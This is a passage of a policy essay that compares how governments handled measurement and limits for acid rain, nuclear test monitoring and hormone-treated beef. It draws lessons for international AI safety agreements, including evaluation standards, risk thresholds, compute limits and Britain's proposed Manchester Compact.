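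Other explanations for the Oslo agreement fit the timing at least as well as the shared data does. West Germany resisted binding cuts until 1982, when it changed its position after reports that its own forests were dying. That was two years before the funding agreement and long before the critical-load maps. In Britain, the government privatised the electricity industry around 1990, and the new companies began replacing coal with gas, which contains very little sulphur. After reunification, many of East Germany's dirtiest plants closed. The Oslo agreement, the *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*, also mentions that the parties expected measures against climate change to reduce sulphur emissions.

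If governments promised only what they already expected to do, the maps did little to reduce total emissions. They better explain the differences between countries' targets, which would have been much harder to defend without a common account of whose sulphur landed where. Separating the two effects would require comparing each country's promise with the cuts its energy plans already implied.

The West German case also suggests how measurement can change what a government wants. Evidence about its own forests can persuade a government when figures about foreign lakes would not. But much of West Germany's evidence came from national research rather than the shared programme.

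### A detection system for nuclear tests

In 1958, President Eisenhower wanted scientists to work out how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests before diplomats negotiated one. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, first objected that technical experts couldn't solve a political problem, then agreed. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), Soviet officials saw the technical talks as a formality on the way to a treaty, while American officials wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

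Experts from eight countries met in Geneva that summer. They thought that tests in the air and the ocean would be easy to detect. Underground tests were harder, because monitors have to tell the tremor of an explosion from that of an earthquake. The experts had data from just one such test, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion called Rainier. (A kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tons of TNT.)

The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events down to 1 kiloton would take about 650 posts. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which would identify 90% of earthquakes equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. The conference left open when inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor. Western governments wanted every unexplained event to lead to an inspection, and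 the Soviet government wanted a veto over each inspection.

The agreement lasted about four months. In October 1958, the United States set off more underground explosions, and their signals were only about 60% as strong as scientists had expected from Rainier. At the end of December, American officials decided to reopen the question. A paper attached to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* reported that the conference's conclusions about 5 kilotons applied "more nearly to about 20 KT". The revised measurement immediately raised the question of where to put the limit, because the officials saw that they would need more inspections, better monitoring or a threshold below which a treaty would permit tests.

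Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data. When scientists from both sides finally met to discuss them in late 1959, they disagreed about almost everything, according to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. They argued over whether the American seismograph was good enough and whether to count readings from stations 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres away, where signals are weak. The Soviet scientists left these readings out, which made the explosions look larger and easier to detect. From the same five explosions, the two sides derived different formulas linking the yield *Y*, in kilotons, to the seismic magnitude *M*, which measures the strength of the tremor.

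| | American scientists | Soviet scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | *M* = 3.65 + log *Y* | *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y* |
| Magnitude of a 1-kiloton explosion | 3.65 | 4.2 |
| Earthquakes per year above that magnitude | 25,000 | 3,000 |

The two formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons and differ more as explosions get smaller, so the scientists disagreed most about the tests that would be easiest to hide. Later measurements in Nevada put a 1-kiloton explosion at magnitude 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the two estimates. At the site in Kazakhstan that the Soviet Union later used, the magnitude for the same yield was about 4.45, higher than either side had proposed.

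In Barth's account, every scientist sided with his own country, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about a ban. Even Hans Bethe, who supported a ban, presented a theory that a country could muffle an explosion up to 300-fold by detonating it in a huge cavern. Barth found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. The data were so limited that honest people could interpret them in their own government's favor.

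Some of the American estimates were also badly wrong. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that the Soviet Union and China would have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that monitors couldn't distinguish from 5-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales report that the number of such earthquakes was about zero by the early 1970s.

In 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union nearly adopted a limit on underground nuclear tests that would have allowed larger explosions in one country than in the other. In February, the United States proposed banning tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, and in March the Soviet Union accepted that figure on the condition that smaller tests also stop for a time. American experts thought the limit corresponded to about 20 kilotons. By later formulas, it corresponds to about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 in Kazakhstan, so Soviet tests there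 would have been limited to a quarter of the yield allowed in Nevada. A limit based on AI test scores would have the same problem if a score of 40% meant much more real-world skill in one company's model than in another's.

By 1961, the United States was asking for 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union, which was offering three. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The experts' work in Geneva probably influenced which tests were banned, since the ban largely covered the places where they had found detection easiest. But the ban also dealt with the public's main worry, radioactive fallout, and let both countries keep developing weapons. Over the next three decades, five nuclear powers and India carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

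Better measurement didn't lead quickly to a tighter limit. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground nuclear tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, but governments didn't complete a treaty banning all tests until 1996.

### From a dispute about rock to a charge of cheating

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how the two governments chose that limit. The head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviet side could reply, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the figure to 150 because the Secretary of Defense insisted on it. Of the three limits, 150 kilotons interfered least with American weapons. Foreign seismic stations could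 have monitored any of them, so the choice didn't depend on what could be measured.

The limit did little to restrict either side. It didn't take effect until April 1976, which gave them almost two years to test larger designs. Some American explosions in that period were two to seven times the limit. The treaty documents also included what officials called the "whoops" clause, which allowed one or two slight, accidental breaches a year.

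Converting tremors into kilotons caused trouble. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and weakens seismic waves, while the rock under the Soviet sites does not, so a formula based on Nevada tests makes Soviet explosions look too large. American scientists had known about the problem since 1965, when the Nevada formula put an 80-kiloton test in Alaska at 300 kilotons.

The later formulas that Richards and Zavales give allow a rough calculation of how much this mattered. A legal 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan would produce a magnitude of about 6.08. On the Nevada formula, the same magnitude means something else:

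| Correction for the difference in rock | Apparent yield of a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|
| None | About 470 kilotons |
| Half of the true difference | About 265 kilotons |
| All of it | 150 kilotons |

(The US government's actual constants were secret, so these figures only illustrate the size of the effect.)

In 1976, the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above the limit. The Carter administration complained privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. The following year, an Air Force review panel accepted that the figures needed correcting but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to be sure it did not underestimate Soviet tests. This choice about which error to risk, much like the choice of a cautious dose curve for a chemical, made legal tests near the limit look like violations. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused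 the Soviet Union of "likely" breaches.

Critics of the treaty drew the opposite lesson from the correction. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* presented it as a way for the Carter administration to avoid confronting Moscow, since tests that had looked like 300 kilotons now counted as compliant. Outsiders can find it hard to tell a scientific correction from a political excuse, but the evidence here favours the correction. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*, a study of Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982, used a different kind of wave and also found a large difference between the sites.

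Even with the right correction, officials disagreed about what the remaining uncertainty meant. Monitoring experts said their method was accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. About half the readings of a test at the 150-kiloton limit would therefore exceed it. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a test they measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. But as van der Vink and Paine point out, a country that set off 300 kilotons would have only about one chance in 40 of a reading as low as 150, so it could hardly count on avoiding detection. In 1988, the director of the arms control agency went further, calling violations likely on the grounds that the United States couldn't yet verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt.

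More data could have settled much of this, and the treaty required the two countries to exchange the true yields of two tests at each distinct site once both had ratified it. But the Senate hadn't approved the treaty, partly because senators doubted the measurements, so the exchange didn't take place until June 1988.

President Reagan asked for a new method instead. Engineers would bury a cable about ten metres from the bomb and time how fast the shock wave crushed it. His administration said this was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, concluded that well-calibrated seismic readings would be about as good. Later that year, Soviet scientists visited Nevada and watched the cable method being used on an American test. It gave readings of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty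 limit, while distant Soviet instruments gave 140. The excess was within the cable method's normal error, so it didn't show that the United States had cheated, but similar readings had counted against the Soviet Union.

van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete ban prolonged the dispute on purpose. They quote a former Pentagon official, Frank Gaffney, who wrote in 1988 that some colleagues welcomed time spent on irrelevant monitoring techniques because it held off demands for a ban. This is unusually direct evidence that governments can use technical work to stall. The two men weren't neutral, however. Paine worked for an environmental group that campaigned on the issue, and van der Vink had directed the congressional study. Their case is helped by the fact that the government itself softened its charge in 1990, when it said only that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet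 tests had been too large.

The two countries agreed on new verification terms in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiments of 1988. They probably helped, but the Cold War was also ending, and the limit mattered less by then because more accurate missiles had reduced the need for very large warheads. Both countries had said since 1976 that they were keeping to 150 kilotons. The measurement dispute delayed ratification and damaged relations, but the limit held, perhaps because neither side badly wanted to exceed it.

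### Hormones in beef

Some farmers give cattle hormones to make them grow faster. The European Community banned the practice in 1988 and applied the ban to imported meat, which shut out much American and Canadian beef. European consumers wanted the ban, and foreign exporters bore a large part of its cost.

World trade rules that took effect in January 1995 tried to separate assessing the health risks of imported food from choosing how much risk to accept. A country that restricts food imports on health grounds must base the restriction on a risk assessment. It may still choose its own level of protection, even one stricter than international standards, but it may not set arbitrarily different levels for similar risks as a disguised way to restrict trade.

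The international standards come from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two United Nations agencies run and a joint panel of scientists advises. According to the Commission's report on its July 1995 session, members "overwhelmingly confirmed" that standards should rest on sound science, but they argued at length over whether to consider anything besides health when setting limits on how much of five growth hormones could safely remain in meat. Spain, for the European Union, asked for a delay and lost by 31 votes to 28. Members adopted the limits by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions, in a secret ballot that the United States had requested.

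At the same session, members considered bovine somatotropin, a hormone that makes dairy cows produce more milk. This time the request for a delay passed by 33 votes to 31. Britain had voted with the rest of the European Union for a delay on beef hormones but voted against a delay on the milk hormone, so members weren't simply voting in fixed blocs.

Further assessment hasn't ended the disagreement. In 2015, Codex members still couldn't agree on limits for the milk hormone, despite a third scientific assessment (DairyReporter, *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard*, 2015). In 2012 they adopted limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes livestock leaner, by 69 votes to 67 (American delegate's report, USDA, 2012). They needed another vote in 2023 to adopt limits for a similar drug, zilpaterol (Jukes, *Maximum residue limits for zilpaterol adopted by Codex Alimentarius Commission*,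 2023).

Part of the reason may be that Codex standards began to matter more. They had been voluntary, and in October 1995 a British minister could still tell Parliament that the new hormone limits were not binding (Hansard, 1995). But a government whose rules match a Codex standard is much better protected in a trade dispute. *The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (Burkard, 2017) describes a body that began as a club of officials who worked by consensus, but decided more by majority vote after the trade rules changed. This fits the idea that governments fight harder over a technical standard once a duty depends on it. It is only a partial explanation, because members had already fought over growth hormones in a vote before 1995. According to Resources for the Future's *Implications of the hormone controversy for international food safety standards*, the outcome of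 that vote lent support to a European test that included need for the new technology as a criterion.

The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization, and a panel ruled against Europe in 1997. Earthjustice, which opposed the ruling, complained in *European Ban on Hormone-Treated Beef Violates World Trade Organization* that the ruling turned voluntary standards into something close to an obligation. On appeal in 1998, judges confirmed that a country may choose a stricter level than Codex, but found that Europe hadn't based its ban on a proper risk assessment.

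Europe kept the ban anyway. In 1999, the United States and Canada imposed retaliatory tariffs worth roughly 117 million US dollars and 11 million Canadian dollars a year. Europe commissioned new assessments and argued that one of the hormones could cause cancer, which American regulators disputed. The two sides therefore disagreed about the evidence as well as about how much risk to accept. In 2009, Europe kept the ban but agreed to admit more beef from untreated cattle, and the United States began to ease its tariffs in return.

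### A common method with national limits

A and B could copy the trade rules. If they agreed on the estimate of $80 million in added damage a year, but A accepted up to $100 million and B only $50 million, the developer could sell the model in A but not in B. B would have to publish the assessment behind its decision and apply the same limit to its own developers, so that it couldn't use safety as an excuse to protect them.

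This arrangement suits harms that fall mainly on the people who use a product. If A tolerates more mistakes from medical chatbots than B does, A's patients bear most of the risk, and B can keep the chatbots out. A shared assessment would also help the two governments tell a genuine safety rule from protectionism, though the beef dispute suggests this could take many years.

Letting each country choose its own limit works much worse for AI-enabled cyberattacks than for beef. Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef protects Europeans whatever Americans eat. But if one country releases a model that helps criminals break into computers, other countries suffer some of the damage whether or not they allow the model. If anyone can download it, they can't even keep it out of their own territory. For these dangers, the most permissive country's limit effectively applies to everyone.

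### What carries over to AI

The shared measurements didn't choose the limit in any of these cases. Helsinki used a round number, the Pentagon's objections produced 150 kilotons, and Codex counted votes. The Oslo targets came closest to following from the science, and even there governments bargained over how quickly to move. Agreement was easier where a limit cost the main parties little or allowed for their different costs. (As with the negotiations Fearon studied, cases that led nowhere may have left no treaty history to read.)

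Nuclear monitoring improved partly because Nevada's rock was the same in 1988 as in 1958, so each new explosion helped scientists correct the formula. AI evaluators have to test a new model every few months, and a test that took as long to negotiate as the Oslo protocol would be obsolete before anyone agreed to it. But evaluators can gather data much faster. An AI institute can run the same exercise a thousand times, whereas the Geneva experts had only one underground explosion to work from.

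AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who owns the technology. The American and Soviet governments owned their bombs and knew the true yields, so they could exchange those figures when they chose to. The US government doesn't own Anthropic's or OpenAI's models and has mostly relied on voluntary testing arrangements. Food regulation offers a partial answer. European rules made pharmaceutical companies apply before officials would consider a residue limit, and a government could similarly make AI developers supply test results before release, though it would still have to convince a rival government that the results were true.

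The hardest difference to overcome is that a bomb has a yield whether or not anyone measures it correctly. Scientists could analyse debris at the test site, learn the yield and use it to check distant seismic readings. A hacking score doesn't measure a fixed quantity like this, because it depends on how testers elicit the model's abilities as well as on the model. When A and B disagree over whether a model scores 25% or 45%, they have no true number to check against. The closest substitute would be a record of real attacks in which investigators could establish how much the model had helped, but collecting one means waiting for the harm that a limit is supposed to prevent.

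## Which agreement should come first

With acid rain, nuclear tests and beef hormones, governments worked on measurement before they argued about limits. Parties to an AI agreement don't have to follow that order. They could agree on a limit first and work out later how to test for it, or negotiate the two together. They could also start with a limit on something easy to measure, such as training compute, and improve the limit over time.

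### Measurement first

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists five priorities for international cooperation on AI, in this order: comparable safety evaluations, verification of developers' safety commitments, incident reporting, rules for AI agents and open models, and help for countries with fewer resources. A Chinese team wrote the report, published in November, though one of the team's two leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, works at Cambridge. The contributors include Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and the British Standards Institution. The report isn't a statement of Chinese government policy, but because China is outside the Network, it is useful evidence of what Chinese experts might accept.

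The argument for starting with evaluations is that the same model can look safe or dangerous depending on the benchmark, risk categories and tasks that testers choose. A regulator in one country can't do much with a result from another if nobody can compare the test conditions. The World Internet Conference recommends that countries begin by exchanging methods and running joint evaluations, then gradually explore recognising each other's results. Recognition would be the most demanding step for governments, because one country would have to accept a finding by another country's institute that a model scores 38% and not 45%.

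Verification would also happen at several levels. Inspectors could review a company's records, test how its models behave, or use technical means such as hardware attestation, in which a chip proves what it has been running.

A practical argument for agreeing on measurement first is that many governments couldn't yet apply a limit on risk. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 40% had relatively stable arrangements for adversarial testing, system-level evaluation and safety audits. However, fewer than 30% had such arrangements for controlling how companies deploy AI, so governments lack ways to stop a model at least as often as they lack ways to test one.

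The five priorities are not a strict sequence. The World Internet Conference calls them interconnected, and it separately recommends setting capability thresholds in advance where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. But agreeing on those thresholds is not one of the five priorities. The main objection is therefore that a government that wants no limit could support the whole list, and agreement on how much risk is acceptable might never come.

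People who want to agree on measurement before limits assume that disagreement about evidence is a large part of the reason limits are delayed. There would be strong evidence against this assumption if two rival governments ran the same test on the same model, got matching scores, and two years later still hadn't said what score would make them act. The history of nuclear testing already counts against it somewhat, because governments completed a full test ban only decades after monitoring had met the original American standard.

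### Limits first

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, made the opposite case before the Paris summit of February 2025. Its *AI risk thresholds* describes consensus on the risks of advanced AI, and on how much risk is acceptable, as the foundation of safety assurance. It recommends that governments adopt interim thresholds stated in words and quantify them where they can. A model would cross one if it could help make biological agents, replicate itself, or alter and improve its own code. Training compute would also have an upper threshold.

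CFG accepts that such thresholds would be imperfect but argues that they would protect the public better than no standards while research continues. It points out that experts in radiology and food safety have set interim limits when they had little data.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter from September 2025, had a similar aim. Its signatories urged governments to agree on red lines, with ways to enforce them, by the end of 2026, which in effect meant drawing the lines before the science was settled. Less than four weeks remain, and the closest the United States and China have publicly come to such an agreement is an understanding on human involvement in major military operations, which Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit.

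A limit can also guide the testers. If A and B agree that no model may copy itself onto other people's computers, their institutes know which test to build next. Without a limit, they may build whatever tests are easiest. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a related proposal by the researcher Luca Righetti to start by "thinking backwards" from evidence that would persuade policymakers to pause development. One example would be a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Testers would then look for a practical test that was nearly as convincing.

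The obvious objection is that nobody can check whether a model has crossed a threshold without a way to measure it. For example, CFG's threshold for a model that can alter and improve its own code can be read loosely or strictly. On the loose reading, a model crosses it by helping an engineer fix the software that will train its successor. On the strict reading, the model would have to redesign itself without help. If A signed with the strict reading in mind and B with the loose one, they would have the same hidden disagreement as over "serious cyberattacks". CFG partly accepts this objection, since it calls shared definitions a "first step" towards compatible standards, although it lists them third.

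The objection is weaker when a breach would be easy to see. If A and B banned developers from publishing the weights of their most capable models, each could see whether the other's companies had done so, though they would still have to agree on which models the ban covered.

If governments miss the deadline in the Global Call, that will mostly show that they didn't want red lines this year, and it will be weak evidence about which agreement should come first. A better test would come after governments sign an agreement that describes a red line in words. If they then disagreed about the first model to come near that line, and still hadn't agreed on a sharper definition after several such models, the case for drawing lines early would look weak.

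### Negotiating both together

A and B could write a single text that sets the test, the conditions for running it, the level that triggers a response and the response itself. The cyber limit in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* has roughly this form. It specifies a hacking exercise, a token budget and a result that triggers extra safeguards.

Negotiating the measurement method and the acceptable level of risk together lets governments trade a concession on one for a concession on the other. Suppose B cares most about the method because it can't see how hard A's testers try. B wants strong elicitation and the right for its own institute to repeat every test. A cares most about the level because its best model scores 45%. Getting its way on the method is worth 2 to A and 4 to B, and getting its way on the level is worth 4 to A and 2 to B. Losing on either is worth 0.

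| | Expected value to A | Expected value to B |
|---|---|---|
| They toss a coin for each issue | 3 | 3 |
| B gets its method now, and they toss a coin for the level later | 2 | 5 |
| B gets its method and A gets its level, in one deal | 4 | 4 |

A and B both do better with the single deal than by tossing coins. B gets tests it can trust, and A gets a limit of 50%, which its current model meets but its next one may not.

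They would struggle to make the same trade in two steps. If A gives way on the method today, it has nothing left to offer when they discuss the level. B may have promised to be generous, but by then B would gain 2 by breaking that promise. A can foresee this, so it has a reason to fight over a method it doesn't much mind. (They could get some of the benefit by agreeing that the common method will lapse unless they also settle a level within two years.)

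The trade works only because A and B care most about different things. If both valued the level at 4 and the method at 2, giving A the level and B the method would leave A with 4 and B with 2. The total would be 6, the same as from tossing coins.

A serious drawback of negotiating the agreements as a package is that one disputed clause can block everything else. In the OECD's chemicals talks, the agreement on laboratory guidelines survived when the one on required tests failed. If negotiators had tied the two together, they might have lost both.

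A package would also become outdated quickly. Once every new model scores above 90% on the agreed exercises, A and B need harder ones, and a 50% limit on the old test doesn't determine the limit on the new one. They could run both tests on a few older models and look for a new limit that stops the same ones. But this works only if both tests rank the models in roughly the same order. When stronger elicitation reversed the ranking of A's and B's models, no new limit could reproduce the old result. A and B would have to bargain again, perhaps every year.

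The case for negotiating the two agreements together would be much weaker if governments all cared most about how much risk is acceptable and would accept almost any sensible method of measuring it. They would have little to trade, and might as well settle the method separately.

### Starting with training compute

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that begins with a limit governments can already measure. A developer that wants to train a model with more than an agreed amount of compute would have to accept audits of the model, information security and risk management. National AI safety institutes would test the model during and after development. If they found the risk unacceptable, the governments that had joined the treaty would have to make sure development paused.

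Training compute suits a first agreement because it depends on large numbers of specialised chips, made by a few companies and run in big data centres. Under the treaty, cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used. Governments could also follow chip sales through customs records, look for data centres in satellite images and inspect sites. These checks are much easier than finding out whether A's testers tried hard enough with their prompts.

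Even so, people who want compute limits disagree about the level, just as the EU and California do. Scholefield and colleagues review proposals for international agreements, all from people who want strict rules. The lowest threshold for regulation in these proposals ranges from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a factor of 10,000. Researchers also disagree about whether to count only the main training run or to include the computation used to improve a model afterwards and to run it.

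Compute also becomes a worse guide to risk as training methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of skill by two-thirds each year. A threshold of 10^25 that just covers a dangerous model today would miss an equally capable one next year, which would need only 3.3 × 10^24. Within two years, the threshold would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^24, and each cut would bring more developers under the treaty. Scholefield and colleagues would let the safety institutes revise the threshold without renegotiating the treaty.

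Training compute also doesn't reflect how people use a finished model, and the same model can handle much longer tasks with a larger token budget. If B's developers have fewer chips than A's and learn to train models with less compute, a compute threshold could stop A's model but miss an equally dangerous one from B.

Scholefield and colleagues recognise these weaknesses and call compute thresholds "necessary if imperfect". In their treaty, the threshold is only an initial filter that determines who faces an audit. But the treaty doesn't define the "unacceptable" risk that would lead to a pause, and it leaves that judgement to the safety institutes. A and B's testers, rather than their diplomats, would therefore have to settle the hardest disagreement between the two countries. A's institute might also be the only one with full access to A's models, and it would know how much A stood to lose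 from a pause.

By contrast, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, argues that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable. It also points out that AISI is not a regulator.

The strongest evidence against starting with compute would be a dangerous model built well below the threshold, such as one that could take over a corporate network but used only a tenth of the permitted compute. Governments could add other criteria if the threshold missed such models only occasionally, but if it missed them often, the treaty would mostly burden the developers with the largest data centres.

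### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on AI safety, the "Manchester Compact". Britain will seek the agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails and one core principle, that humans must always keep control of AI systems.

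| Guardrail | Type | What remains to be settled |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in | A limit, with some measurement | How much loss of control is too much, and who must step in |
| Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly | Disclosure | Which incidents count, and how quickly |
| Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks | Checking | What standard the experts apply, and what access they get |
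| The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | A limit on use | How much misuse is tolerable, and what developers must do to prevent it |

None of the guardrails specifies a level of risk or a required response to a particular test result. The core principle has the same difficulty as CFG's interim thresholds, even though it sounds like a red line. Suppose an AI system designs its own successor and an engineer approves the design after reading a one-page summary. A and B might disagree about whether a human was in control. This case is close to Burnham's main worry, which is that AI development may soon involve little or no human direction.

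AISI is due to supply the measurement part. The Prime Minister's Office promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December. AISI had not published them by 30 November, and it isn't clear whether it has published any since. Standards that cover only how to test models and report results will extend what the Network already does. If they also set a level of risk and the response it requires, Britain will have proposed agreeing on measurement and acceptable risk together.

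In practice, the Compact seems likely to put agreement on measurement first, although Burnham presents it as a firm limit. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of an analysis by Politico, describes Britain's first task at the G20 as getting agreement on technical standards, with the four guardrails as a basis. Britain is also offering AISI's expertise to other countries.

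Britain is asking other governments to accept guardrails that it hasn't yet put into its own law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law. Less than two weeks before Burnham's announcement, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had identified ten gaps in Britain's rules. The first is that Britain has no definitions of acceptable harms or risk thresholds. Britain also has no statutory right to examine models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt deployment. If another country asked what Britain would do when a model failed an AISI test, Burnham could not cite any legal power to act.

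This order has a reasonable defence. As the committee notes, companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, and they are beyond Britain's jurisdiction. A British law would also do little to stop criminals abroad from using a dangerous model against British hospitals. Still, Britain could define acceptable risk at home while it negotiates abroad, which would give its diplomats a definite proposal. The committee recommends legislation and an international convention on AI safety together, and is now collecting evidence on how Britain could secure such a convention in 2027.

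### How the United States and China have responded

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. Neither government appears to have replied publicly to the Compact in the first few days after Burnham's announcement, but their earlier positions give some indication of how they might respond.

Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, reported on 1 September that American officials would press other members not to create new AI oversight bodies. According to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*, G20 ministers then largely went along with this and announced a set of "Carolina Principles". Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) lists Chinese representatives among the ministers who issued a consensus statement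 on 2 September, which covered subjects including innovation policy, workforce training and standards.

China has also been building its own institution. In July, 29 countries, not including the United States, signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters in China. The Chinese government may therefore prefer to discuss AI rules there, or at the United Nations, rather than join a British initiative. But Burnham's core principle shouldn't be hard for China to endorse, since Xi had said in Shenzhen eleven days earlier that AI should remain under human control.

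Common testing standards probably have the best chance of support from both the United States and China, because they don't require a new international body and ministers have already endorsed cooperation on standards in general terms. Independent checks will be harder to agree on. National institutes could carry them out without a new organisation, but each country would have to decide whether to trust the other's institute or let foreign experts examine its best models.
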